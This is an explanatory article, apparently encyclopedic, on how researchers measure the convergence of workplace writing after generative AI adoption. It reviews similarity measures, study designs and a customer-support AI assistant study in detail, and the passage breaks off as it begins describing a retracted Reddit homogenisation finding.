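# Homogenisation of workplace writing after generative AI adoption

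## What it means for writing to converge, and how it is measured

Writing converges, or homogenises, when the texts that different people write become more alike. At work, those texts are support chats, emails, reports, cover letters, research papers and, loosely speaking, computer code. The subject drew wide attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Abdulhai, White and colleagues report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) that more than a billion people now use such models every week, most often for help with writing.

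If thousands of employees who used to phrase things in their own way now take suggestions from the same model, their phrasing may drift toward a common form, and that form may be the model's. This may not happen, because workers can ignore suggestions, rewrite them or ask for something unusual, so researchers have to measure it. Three claims are easy to confuse: that workers' writing has changed, that workers write more like each other, and that workers write more like the model. Any of these can be true while another is false.

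### Three quantities

Each claim is measured by a different quantity. Let $x_i$ be worker $i$'s text, converted into a list of numbers, and let $s(x, y)$ be a similarity score that reaches 1 when two lists match.

Within-person change is the distance between a worker's later text and the same worker's text from before the AI tool arrived:

$$W_i = 1 - s(x_i^{\text{before}},\, x_i^{\text{after}})$$

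A person's writing always varies somewhat over time, with or without an AI tool. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) compared customer support agents' weekly chats with the same agents' chats from the month before they got an AI assistant. Even before the assistant arrived, an agent's similarity to their own earlier text was only 0.67, because customers and their problems kept changing. A change in writing therefore matters only if it departs from that ordinary level.

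Between-worker similarity is the average similarity over all pairs of workers in the same period. With $n$ workers,

$$B = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} s(x_i, x_j)$$

Strictly speaking, homogenisation is a rise in $B$. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) gives a shortcut for calculating $B$ when $s$ is cosine similarity (defined below) and every list has length one. The shortcut is to add up all the lists, square the length of the sum, subtract $n$ and divide the result by $n(n-1)$. In a large group, $B$ is therefore very nearly the squared length of the average list. Anything that all the texts share raises $B$, including a compulsory greeting, a legal disclaimer or a quirk of the software that made the lists.

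Distance to the model is the average gap between what each worker wrote and what the model would write for the same task, $m_i$:

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - s(x_i, m_i)\bigr)$$

Convergence towards a model's own writing is hard to measure because researchers have to run the model on the workers' tasks, and its output depends on the version and the prompt. They often use a proxy instead, such as the share of texts that a detection program attributes to a model.

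### From text to numbers

The simplest way to represent a text as numbers is to count its words or phrases. Raw counts give a lot of weight to words like "the" and "please", which do little to distinguish one writer from another. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying the count of a term in a text by the logarithm of $N/n_t$, where $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the term. A term that occurs in every text gets weight zero, since $\log 1 = 0$, and a rare term gets a high weight. TF-IDF does not account for synonyms, so it treats "fix" and "repair" as no more related than "fix" and "banana".

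An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred long, that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a small public embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. With this model, a request for help with logging in and a question about why a login has failed have a similarity score of 0.68, though they share few words.

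To compare two lists, most studies use cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k y_k^2}}$$

Cosine similarity compares two texts as lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the numbers are phrase counts, doubling every count in a text leaves the score unchanged, so length alone has no effect. If they are embeddings, text length can still affect the score.

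Whether a cosine of 0.9 is high depends on what unrelated texts score, which varies enormously between embedding models. Liu and Shu ran random pairs of Reddit comments through three models. The average cosine was 0.11 under mpnet, 0.52 under BGE and 0.92 under DeBERTa, which had not been trained to judge sentence similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in a simple class of linear models, settings that a developer picks during training can control the cosines, and in some cases the cosines are not even unique. They expect similar problems in deep networks, which their proofs do not cover. The level of a cosine is therefore hard to interpret by itself, but a change under a fixed embedding model is more informative, provided that nothing else about the texts has shifted.

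Jensen–Shannon divergence takes another route. It treats a text as a probability distribution, meaning the share of all its words that each word makes up. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with midpoint $r = (p+q)/2$,

$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{r_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{r_k}$$

Terms with a zero share add nothing. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for texts that have no word in common. Comparing each distribution with the midpoint keeps the result finite when one writer uses a word that the other never does. Abdulhai and colleagues apply the divergence to plain word counts. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) defines style as a distribution over linguistic features (word choices, sentence constructions, linking phrases). It measures diversity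 as the average divergence over pairs of authors, and distance to the model as the average divergence between each author and the model. These are $B$ and $M$ with divergence in place of similarity.

### A worked example

Suppose two workers end each email with one of three phrases: "no worries", "happy to help" or "kindly advise". Over five emails, worker A uses them 4, 1 and 0 times, and worker B uses them 0, 1 and 4 times. For the same five emails, the model uses them 1, 3 and 1 times.

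The two workers' counts have almost nothing in common. Their products add up to $4 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 4 = 1$, and each list has length $\sqrt{17}$, so the cosine is $1/17$, or 0.06. Each worker's similarity to the model is $7/(\sqrt{17}\sqrt{11})$, or 0.51. The table shows the effects of three different changes.

| Counts for A and B | Each worker and own earlier text | A and B | Each worker and the model |
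|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (4,1,0) and (0,1,4) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Both lean toward the model: (2,2,1) and (1,2,2) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Both settle on (4,0,4) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| They swap habits: (0,1,4) and (4,1,0) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

In the row where both workers lean toward the model, everything moves together, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about AI and sameness. In the (4,0,4) row, each worker has picked up the other's pet phrase and dropped "happy to help", as colleagues who read each other's emails might. Their writing has become identical while moving away from the model's. A rise in between-worker similarity therefore does not by itself show that AI caused it. In the last row, both workers' writing has changed almost completely, but the group is exactly as varied as before.

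Jensen–Shannon divergence leads to the same conclusions. The divergence between the workers falls from 0.80 to 0.05 when they shift toward the model. Each worker's divergence from the model starts at 0.31 and either falls to 0.04 or, with (4,0,4), rises to 0.40.

Evidence that workers' writing has converged on the model's is also evidence of homogenisation, but the reverse is not true. If every worker's text on a task comes close to the model's text on that task, their texts must also be close to one another, because two points near a third cannot be far apart. This rule holds exactly for the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence.

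The choice of representation also affects the result. With TF-IDF weights from the three starting texts, "happy to help" has a weight of zero, because A, B and the model all use it. The (4,0,4) workers, who looked far from the model on raw counts, would then match it perfectly. A collection of three texts is an extreme case, but researchers face the same choice in real studies, and two reasonable representations can give different results for the same change.

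### Style and content

Writing can converge in voice, in content or in both. Two support agents can give the same instructions in quite different voices, and one agent can explain two unrelated problems in the same voice. Most discussion of AI and lost individuality is about voice, while claims that AI narrows thinking are about content.

In computer code, the method a program uses can be separated fairly cleanly from its wording. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) represents each program in two ways, with TF-IDF over its literal tokens and with an embedding from a model trained to find code that does a given job. To check that the two measures pick up different things, he built artificial programs by combining five ways of solving a problem with five ways of naming variables. The embedding grouped these programs by how they solved the problem, while TF-IDF grouped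 them by naming convention.

General-purpose embeddings mostly follow meaning but also respond to wording, so a rise in cosine similarity could come from either. Some researchers have therefore tried to build embeddings of style alone, usually by training a network to tell whether two texts are by the same person. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* that a network can do this by recognising the topic, because people keep returning to their favourite topics. They used the conversation each text came from to control for content, and the resulting representations captured style more independently of content. *StyleDistance* (2024) goes further and trains on artificial parallel texts, in which a language model expresses the same content in different styles.

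None of these methods fully separates style from content. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) concludes that complete separation may not be possible, because some aspects of writing belong to both. For example, "Happy to help" is both a mannerism and an offer.

Researchers can also measure convergence in style without embeddings, by scoring each text on a single property and tracking the variance of the scores. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) do this for writing complexity in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. This is related to the pairwise approach because the average squared difference between two randomly chosen writers is twice the variance, so a fall in variance means that writers have become more alike on that property. The measure is narrow, however. If writers grew more alike in complexity but less alike in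 vocabulary, the variance would show only the change in complexity.

### How the studies work

A measure can show that writing changed, but whether the change can be attributed to an AI tool depends on the study's design. Most studies in this field use one of three designs.

The one closest to an experiment is the staggered rollout. A firm gives the tool to some workers earlier than others, and the workers who are still waiting show what would have happened without it. The calculation is a difference-in-differences, the change among people who got the tool minus the change among people who did not. Suppose that similarity to one's own earlier text falls from 0.70 to 0.60 among workers with the tool, and from 0.70 to 0.67 among the rest, because tax season has altered everybody's chats. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.07, not 0.10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose firm handed out its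 assistant as training places came free, write the general version for their main outcomes as

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the outcome for worker $i$ in month $t$. $\delta_t$ absorbs anything that affects all workers in that month. The worker fixed effect, $\alpha_i$, absorbs anything permanent about that worker, so the regression in effect compares workers with themselves. $AI_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 when the worker gets the tool, $X_{it}$ holds controls such as months on the job, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term, and $\beta$ is the effect of interest.

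This approach assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Researchers can check this only for the period before the tool was introduced. If the effect grows with months of use, the plain regression can also be biased, in part because it compares workers who have just received the tool with workers who already have it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their productivity estimates with several newer methods that account for this bias.

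Between-worker similarity does not fit the design neatly because it is a property of pairs of workers, not individuals. In the email example, suppose only worker A gets the tool and moves to (2,2,1), while B writes as before. The similarity between them rises from 0.06 to 0.49, even though B's writing hasn't changed. An analyst who treats B as an unaffected comparison would therefore understate the effect of the tool.

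Often there is no untreated group at all, because ChatGPT became available to everyone on the same day. Researchers then turn to an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend jumps or bends at a given date. Burtch's version amounts to

$$y_t = a + b\,t + D_t\,(c + d\,t) + e_t$$

where $t$ counts months from ChatGPT's release, $D_t$ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, and $e_t$ is noise. The old trend is $b$, and it reaches the level $a$ at the release. A sudden jump at that date is $c$, and a change of slope afterwards is $d$. For a tool that spread over months and years, a change of slope is the more plausible signature. Sourati and colleagues fit a close relative of this model to monthly variance in stories, news articles and research abstracts.

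The design is weaker than one based on a rollout. Its coefficients include the effects of everything else that happened around the end of 2022, and the estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. If the trend had already flattened some months earlier, there can appear to be a break at a date when nothing happened.

In controlled rewriting, researchers have a model revise texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, then compare the revisions with the originals. This keeps author, topic and occasion the same in both sets, but it does not capture how people actually use the models. Sourati and colleagues had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts. Across their datasets and models, rewriting cut the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50%, while 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their originals.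 They take the high similarity as a sign that the meaning survived. This is reasonable evidence, although the 0.95 figure would be more informative alongside the score for unrelated texts under the same embedding model.

Any revision changes a text, with or without AI, so comparing a model's revision only with the original can make the model look more intrusive than it is. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used 86 student essays from 2021 that came with comments from a human expert and the students' own second drafts. They gave three models the same first drafts and comments, so each model revision can be compared with a human one. The students' edits were small and moved the essays in many directions in embedding space, while the models' edits were larger and moved them in much the same direction. Whether changes to each person's writing homogenise the group depends on this direction, because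 moderate changes toward one place make the texts more alike, while even large changes in scattered directions leave them as varied as before.

Rewriting experiments cannot show how people behave, because they assume that every author accepts every edit. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of whether traces of a researcher's first language survive in English abstracts, had one model rewrite all of its texts. It treats the result as an upper bound, because many researchers do not use a model and those who do probably apply it to parts of a text. That seems right for polishing, but an email that a model writes from a one-line request may well be closer to the model's own style than any edited draft would be.

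### What can go wrong

The most common threat to these measurements is a change of topic. If every customer asks about tax forms in March, support chats will look more alike that month even if no agent's style has changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own text comparison only suggestive for this reason. Burtch holds the topic constant by comparing programs only with others from the same contest, where everyone faces the same problem. By contrast, Liu and Shu include a check that compares only comments from different discussion threads, so that a shared thread cannot create the similarity. Both approaches help, but neither removes the effect of a drift in subject matter within a contest or across a whole forum.

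Average similarity can also rise because the group of writers changes. If many newcomers rely heavily on AI, the average goes up even if no established writer changes anything. Burtch therefore reruns his analysis on writers who had entered a contest before ChatGPT's release, with a fixed effect for each, to compare earlier and later work by the same people. This shows whether individuals moved closer to their peers, but it leaves out the newcomers, whose similar writing is also part of what readers encounter. A few very prolific writers can distort an average too, so one of Liu and Shu's measures merges each author's comments in a month into a single list before comparing.

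Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Many of the most interesting claims are that weaker workers start to write like stronger ones. Testing this requires sorting workers into weak and strong, usually by past performance, which is partly luck. If half of the variation in a quarter's scores is chance, a worker who scored 10 points below average should on average score only 5 points below in the next quarter, even without any help. The gap between the two groups will therefore shrink after the sorting.

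Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank agents on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over the previous quarter. Bad luck, such as a run of unusually difficult customers, can lower an agent's ranking and also affect what the agent writes. When the researchers compare the text of high- and low-skill agents, they fix the groups at the date of adoption for agents with the AI assistant, but re-sort agents without it every month. As luck fades, the text of the fixed groups can become more similar. This is much less likely in the re-sorted groups, so part of any gap between the two comparisons could arise without AI.

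A good test of whether convergence is only regression to the mean comes from labour economics. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) tests whether high earners lose more when they lose a job. As a check, the study assigns imaginary job losses to workers who kept their jobs. High earners also lost more earnings after the imaginary job losses, so regression to the mean explained some of the original pattern, but not all of it. The equivalent for writing would be to sort workers who never got the tool by their performance before an invented adoption date, and see whether their texts become more alike anyway.

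### Supplied text and learned style

Suppose a study survives all of this and between-worker similarity really did rise because of the tool. The workers may still write exactly as they always did. If an assistant proposes a sentence and two agents both click to accept it, their chats match, and neither agent has learned anything. Alternatively, after months of reading the assistant's sentences, both may have begun to produce such sentences unaided. With the tool switched on the two cases look the same. To separate them one needs text that the same workers write after adoption with the tool switched off:

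$$B_{\text{on}} - B_{\text{before}} = (B_{\text{off}} - B_{\text{before}}) + (B_{\text{on}} - B_{\text{off}})$$

The first bracket is the learned part of the convergence and the second is the supplied part. The learned part is more durable because it stays with the worker. The supplied part disappears when the firm cancels its subscription and changes when the vendor updates the model.

Little text is available from people who had used an AI tool and then wrote without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied software outages, when the assistant stopped making suggestions, and found signs that agents had learned from it, but they measured how long chats took, not how agents worded them. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), a laboratory study of 61 college students, had some of them do creative tasks with ChatGPT over five days while the others worked alone. When the ChatGPT group worked without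 it on the seventh day and again after 30 days, their creative performance fell back to its old level, but their ideas remained more alike. This is direct evidence of a lasting effect, though it comes from a small group of students and concerns ideas more than phrasing.

Spontaneous speech helps show whether people have learned a model's vocabulary, because speakers don't accept AI suggestions mid-conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) examined over a million hours of recordings and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly in spontaneous speech after its release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a rise in unscripted speech, but it was moderate, while the same words rose sharply in writing. The gap suggests that most of the change in writing comes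 from text the tool supplied and a smaller part from learned vocabulary, which should have risen in speech and writing together. Even that smaller part is uncertain, because some of these words may have been growing more common before ChatGPT and there is no population without access to compare with.

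## Customer support chats

Before ChatGPT, researchers could still compare people who worked with a language model to colleagues in the same job who had none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this at a customer support operation that introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. Their data end in June 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT's release, so agents without the assistant could not turn to ChatGPT instead. The study first circulated in April 2023 and appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It is mainly about productivity, but a shorter analysis of the agents' wording supports the most favourable view of convergence, that an AI tool can pass the best workers' habits on to everyone else.

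### The firm and its assistant

The firm is a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not name it, although a prompt in their appendix mentions Intuit's customer support team. They had the text of about 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, starting in September 2019. Some agents worked for the firm and others for outsourcing companies, and 89% were outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. The agents answered technical questions from small business owners. Chats lasted 40 minutes on average, mostly spent finding out what was wrong. Each new chat went to whichever agent was free.

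The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which a separate software vendor adapted in two stages. The vendor first trained it further on a large set of past support conversations, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. This training gave more weight to chats by top performers. The vendor then trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right documentation and avoided unprofessional language.

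Top performers were given extra weight because much of what good agents do is hard to write down in a manual. For example, the best agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a fix, which takes time at first but saves them from solving the wrong problem. A model trained on many good and bad chats can pick up such habits without anyone spelling them out.

During a chat, the agent saw suggested replies and links to the firm's internal documentation. Some suggestions were stock phrases, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", while others depended on what the customer had already said. An earlier version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives the example of a customer who cannot track employees' hours during business trips. If the customer has the premium version of the software, the agent has to find a fault, but a customer with the standard version needs to upgrade.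 Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. The assistant showed nothing on topics with too little training data.

### Who got the assistant

Agents could use the assistant only after a three-hour online training session. Only two of the vendor's employees ran these sessions, alongside their other work, and the firm had paid for a limited number of places. Managers chose who attended and tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not face long waits. As a result, colleagues in the same office started using the assistant at different times. In the average team, 5% of active agents had it in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. During the study, 1,636 agents worked with the assistant and about 3,500 never did.

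This staggered start allows a difference-in-differences comparison, but it was not random. Agents who later got the assistant were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 among those who never got it. The regression removes such permanent differences. Managers might also have timed the training to suit particular agents, so the researchers also ran a version based on the date each agent's team first got access. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour, which suggests that such timing had not inflated the main result. The firm had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers could not identify its control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the tool with untreated agents in general and found a gain of 0.20 problems an hour.

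Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents' skill only against others with the same employer. They averaged each agent's ranks for speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months, then split the agents into fifths. "High-skill" below means the top fifth and "low-skill" the bottom fifth. The ranking reflects how well agents did on the firm's targets, so a high-skill agent is not necessarily a good writer.

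The AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average (14% in the 2023 version of the paper). Low-skill agents gained 36%, while high-skill agents had no measurable gain. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant, while those with over a year of experience hardly changed. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who did not. The average gain ranges from 0.22 to 0.58 problems an hour, depending on the statistical method.

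The weakest agents may have gained because the assistant passed on what the strongest agents do. If so, the weakest agents' chats should have started to read more like those of the strongest, and the text analysis tests whether they did.

### How the wording changed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned the conversations into embeddings and compared them by cosine similarity. To track how each agent's writing changed, they measured how similar the agent's chats in other weeks were to those from the four weeks before the assistant arrived. Similarity held steady at 0.67 before the assistant, then dropped by about half a standard deviation afterwards. If agents' wording had already been drifting, weeks further from the reference period would have scored lower even before the assistant arrived. They interpret the drop as a sign that agents were sending different messages, and not just typing the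 same ones faster. Low-skill agents changed more than high-skill agents.

Without the assistant, the average similarity between the chats of high-skill and low-skill agents stayed at 0.55. Among agents with the assistant, it rose from 0.55 to 0.61, which is also about half a standard deviation. For comparison, agents score 0.67 against their own earlier chats, so the increase closed half of the initial 0.12 gap to that level.

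The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because customers' questions may have changed too. Half of all chats at this firm were about payroll, taxes or account access, and the rollout extended into the American tax season.

A change in questions that affected all agents is an unlikely explanation, though. Chats went to whichever agent was free, so agents with and without the assistant should have faced a similar mix of questions each day, and similarity among the agents without it did not change. A change that affected only agents with the assistant is harder to rule out. Those agents worked at 17 of the firm's 25 locations, and agents in different places may have worked different hours and met different customers. The best check would be to compare high- and low-skill agents on the same topic, such as payroll. The researchers sorted the chats by topic for another part of the study,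 but they do not report this comparison.

There are also some doubts about the measurement itself:

- The main paper refers to agents' text, but the appendix describes embeddings of "agent-customer conversations". If customers' messages were part of what the researchers compared, some of the rise could come from customers.
- Agents with the assistant handled 188 chats a month, against 83 among agents who never got it. If the researchers averaged each agent's chats before comparing them, this alone would raise the similarity, because an average over more chats contains less noise.
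- Regression to the mean could also bring the skill groups closer together, because the study fixed them only for agents with the assistant. The researchers looked for this problem in their productivity results. Output rose among weak, middling and strong agents alike after adoption, when luck alone would have made the strong ones fall back. They report no such check for wording.

Even taken at face value, the rise from 0.55 to 0.61 does not quite show that low-skill agents caught up. It covers only pairs with one agent from each group. Let $S_{HL}$ be the average similarity of such pairs, and $S_{HH}$ and $S_{LL}$ the average similarity of two high-skill agents and of two low-skill agents. When every embedding has length one and the groups are large, the squared distance between the average high-skill text and the average low-skill text is

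$$D^2 = S_{HH} + S_{LL} - 2S_{HL}$$

If two agents of the same skill level had a similarity of 0.62 before the assistant (an invented figure, because the study does not give the real one), then $D^2$ was $0.62 + 0.62 - 1.10 = 0.14$. If same-skill similarity stayed at 0.62 while $S_{HL}$ rose from 0.55 to 0.61, $D^2$ fell to 0.02, and the low-skill agents came to write much like the high-skill ones. But if same-skill similarity also rose by 0.06, to 0.68, $D^2$ stayed at 0.14. This is also a kind of homogenisation, because all the agents became more alike, but a reader could still tell the two groups apart as easily as before.

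### Best practice or the model's own style

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the first case, writing in the abstract of the 2023 version that the model seemed to spread the best practices of more able workers. But the vendor had trained the model to imitate those same workers, so an agent who drifts towards the model's style will also drift towards the best colleagues. The similarity scores cannot separate the two kinds of drift.

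Some other results do support the idea that skilled agents' practices spread. High-skill agents' chats from before and after the assistant was introduced had an average similarity of 0.67, the same as the usual month-to-month similarity for agents in general. The top agents' writing may therefore have changed very little, even though they followed the assistant's suggestions about as often as everyone else. The simplest explanation is that many suggestions were close to what they would have written anyway.

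The gains also depended on what the customer was asking about, which suggests that the assistant supplied knowledge as well as phrasing. Chats about the most common problems became about 10% shorter, and those about moderately rare problems 14% shorter. Among equally rare problems, agents saved the most time on those they had personally seen least. Friendlier stock phrases would presumably have helped about equally on every topic. This affects how to interpret the text results, because the embedding responds mostly to meaning. Two agents who start giving the same correct answer to a payroll question will look more alike, but few people would count that as a loss of individuality.

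Some of the model's style came from GPT-3's original training rather than from top agents, and some came from the vendor's second stage of training, which pushed replies towards empathy and professional language. Low-skill agents' chats became more similar to those of high-skill agents, but the comparison uses chats from a time when high-skill agents were also accepting the assistant's suggestions. Some of the overlap may therefore be text that the assistant supplied to both groups.

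Comparing low-skill agents' later chats with what high-skill agents wrote before the assistant arrived would help show whether the weaker agents had learned skilled practice. If they had, their chats should have moved towards those earlier ones too. It would also be useful to measure how far agents' messages were from the assistant's suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could have calculated this, because their data contained both the suggestions and the messages, but they do not report it.

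The closest measure they report is how often agents followed the suggestions, which averaged 38%, with the middle half of agents between 23% and 50%. This rate counts a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, and it excludes messages without a suggestion. It is an imperfect guide to the model's influence, since an agent who had always opened with "Happy to help" would count as following the assistant when it proposed the same words. Still, agents did not follow most suggestions, which may be why the rise in similarity was modest.

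Agents followed more suggestions over time. Those with over a year of experience followed 30% at first, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but the two groups' rates were level after five months. The third of agents with the lowest rate in their first month followed under 20% of suggestions, but had raised that rate by more than half by the fifth month. Any convergence caused by the suggested text would have grown as agents used more of it. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so agents today may well accept a larger share of an assistant's suggestions.

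### Sounding like a native speaker

There is clearer evidence that the agents' writing moved towards standard American English. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Gemini, a Google language model, score each agent's side of the conversation from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to understand and on "native fluency", meaning how likely it was that a native speaker of American English had written it. The two scores can differ. For example, "I could care less" is illogical but sounds American, while "have a blessed day", a common sign-off among Filipino agents, is correct but sounds foreign to many Americans.

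| Score (1 to 5) | Middle half of agents before the assistant | Average gain | Gain, US agents | Gain, Philippine agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | 4.28 to 4.67 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Native fluency | 4.26 to 4.65 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Agents' scores were already high and close together, so a gain of 0.25 on the five-point scale is about two thirds of the gap between agents at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Agents in the Philippines gained more than agents in the United States on both scores.

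Native fluency in effect measures how close an agent's writing is to one national norm. Gemini was told to look for American vocabulary, idioms and cultural references, and for the absence of other dialects. A rise in the score therefore means that agents' writing became more American, and "have a blessed day" counts against an agent even though every customer understands it. The rise in ease of understanding is more clearly an improvement, because it has nothing to do with where the writer comes from.

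One weakness is that a language model did the scoring, and language models may favour text written by other language models. The researchers compared Gemini's scores with those of human reviewers on 100 random chats for each measure. The averages were close, at 4.29 and 4.22 for native fluency and 4.31 and 4.40 for ease of understanding. But similar averages do not show that Gemini and the reviewers gave high scores to the same chats, or that they agreed about the chats in which the assistant had supplied the text.

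### When the assistant went down

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the assistant's outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to test whether agents had learned anything from it. On 10 September 2020, for example, one of the vendor's engineers crashed the system with a load test, and almost all chats went without suggestions. If agents had only been relying on the assistant, their chats should have returned to their old length whenever it failed.

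Chats were 10 to 15% shorter than before adoption when the assistant was working, and 15 to 25% shorter during outages. The improvement during outages seemed to grow with experience. Agents who lost the assistant after three months were much faster than before adoption, but those who lost it after one month were not. Agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month showed the gain, while those who had followed few did not. The researchers suggest that agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts.

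The detailed estimates are less clear than this summary. Outages were rare, and the estimated change in chat length varies widely from week to week, from slightly longer five weeks after adoption to 8.5 minutes shorter two weeks later. The agents who followed the most suggestions were also getting faster before adoption. Their chats were about 4 minutes longer six weeks before adoption than just before it, and the difference shrank steadily in between, so at least some of their speed during outages may have nothing to do with the assistant. The estimates for normal periods show no comparable trend. The outage test therefore reasonably suggests that agents learned something, but it is weaker evidence than the main productivity result.

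The outage result also concerns only speed. Agents could have learned to diagnose a payroll fault faster and still gone straight back to their own phrasing when the assistant was down. The researchers used chat length because the firm recorded solved problems only by the month, which is too coarse for an outage of a few hours. They do not report whether the wording of high- and low-skill agents stayed similar during the outage, although the data already included the chats needed to check. That comparison would show whether agents had learned to write alike or the assistant had been supplying the similar wording.

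### How customers reacted

There is little sign that suggested replies annoyed customers by sounding corporate or insincere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average was 0.14, and the assistant raised it by 0.18, which is half a standard deviation. Customers were friendlier to all groups of agents, with the largest improvement for agents of low to lower-middle skill and experience.

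The agents' own tone score rose by only 0.02. It already averaged about 0.9 because the firm trained its agents to be extremely polite, so on this measure the assistant had almost no variety to remove. Many workplaces impose a house style, and the effect of an AI tool has to be judged against that style rather than against how employees would write without one.

Customers also asked for a manager in fewer chats, with the share falling by 0.9 percentage points. The researchers describe this as a drop of almost 25% from a baseline of about 6%, but 0.9 points is 15% of 6%. The 25% figure fits the average of 3.8% in their table. Either way, customers seem to have had more confidence in the agents, particularly the less skilled ones, although the estimates by skill are noisy.

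The average score in post-chat satisfaction surveys was about 80 before agents had the assistant and stayed there. Customers were evidently in a better mood during the chats but no more likely to recommend the agent afterwards. It is hard to know how much of the better mood came from the wording, because agents were also solving problems faster, which would improve customers' moods too. Agents who followed more suggestions gained more in productivity, about 25% in the top fifth against 10% in the bottom fifth, but they may have differed in other ways too.

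None of these measures can capture the harm of agents sounding alike, because each customer sees only their own chat and cannot tell that thousands of others received similar sentences. The results do show that moderate convergence did not make individual conversations worse on average in a job where the goal is to fix a customer's software.

### The top agents

The most skilled agents were the exception. With the assistant, they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Both declines were statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's suggestions may distract top agents, or that these agents may accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one with more effort. The second explanation fits how the firm paid its agents. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's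 pay, and these depended on targets such as the number of chats per hour. An agent can therefore earn more by accepting a decent suggestion and moving on to the next customer.

Top agents nevertheless followed more suggestions over time, at about the same pace as everyone else. This worries the researchers because the assistant is trained on top agents' chats. If those agents stop working out their own answers, later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from and may handle new problems badly. The vendor's training method could make this worse because it gives extra weight to top agents' chats, which increasingly contain the assistant's own suggestions.

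There was no sign of such a decline during the study. The vendor updated the model with new data during the rollout, and agents who joined late, starting with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early. But the rollout took less than a year, and the firm's products and its customers' questions were fairly stable. A shortage of new solutions would show up when the software or the tax rules changed and the old answers stopped working.

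One remedy the researchers raise is to pay skilled agents for the training data they produce. Under the existing bonuses, an agent who finds a better answer gets no credit when the model suggests it to thousands of others. A manager told the researchers that some contact centres already have high-skill workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

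## A Reddit finding that turned out to be about text length

The support-chat comparison, like most studies of homogenisation, relies on the average cosine similarity between embeddings. In 2026 a finding based on the same measure did not hold up when its own author rechecked it. The finding concerned political comments on Reddit, a discussion site, so it is not direct evidence about workplace writing. But a study of office emails could have the same problem, particularly if an AI tool makes the emails longer.

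In August, Liu (2026) reported in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology* that conservative Reddit users had begun writing more alike around the time of ChatGPT's release, while progressive users had not. Liu withdrew the finding in November after reanalysing the same 6,056,593 comments. Liu and Shu identified the source of the error in a companion paper that month.

### The original claim

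The comments date from 2019 to 2025 and come from r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, two forums where people put questions to one political side. Users show their politics in a label beside their name, and Liu sorted 136 of these labels into left, right and centre. For each group and month, Liu converted the comments into embeddings with DeBERTa and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs.

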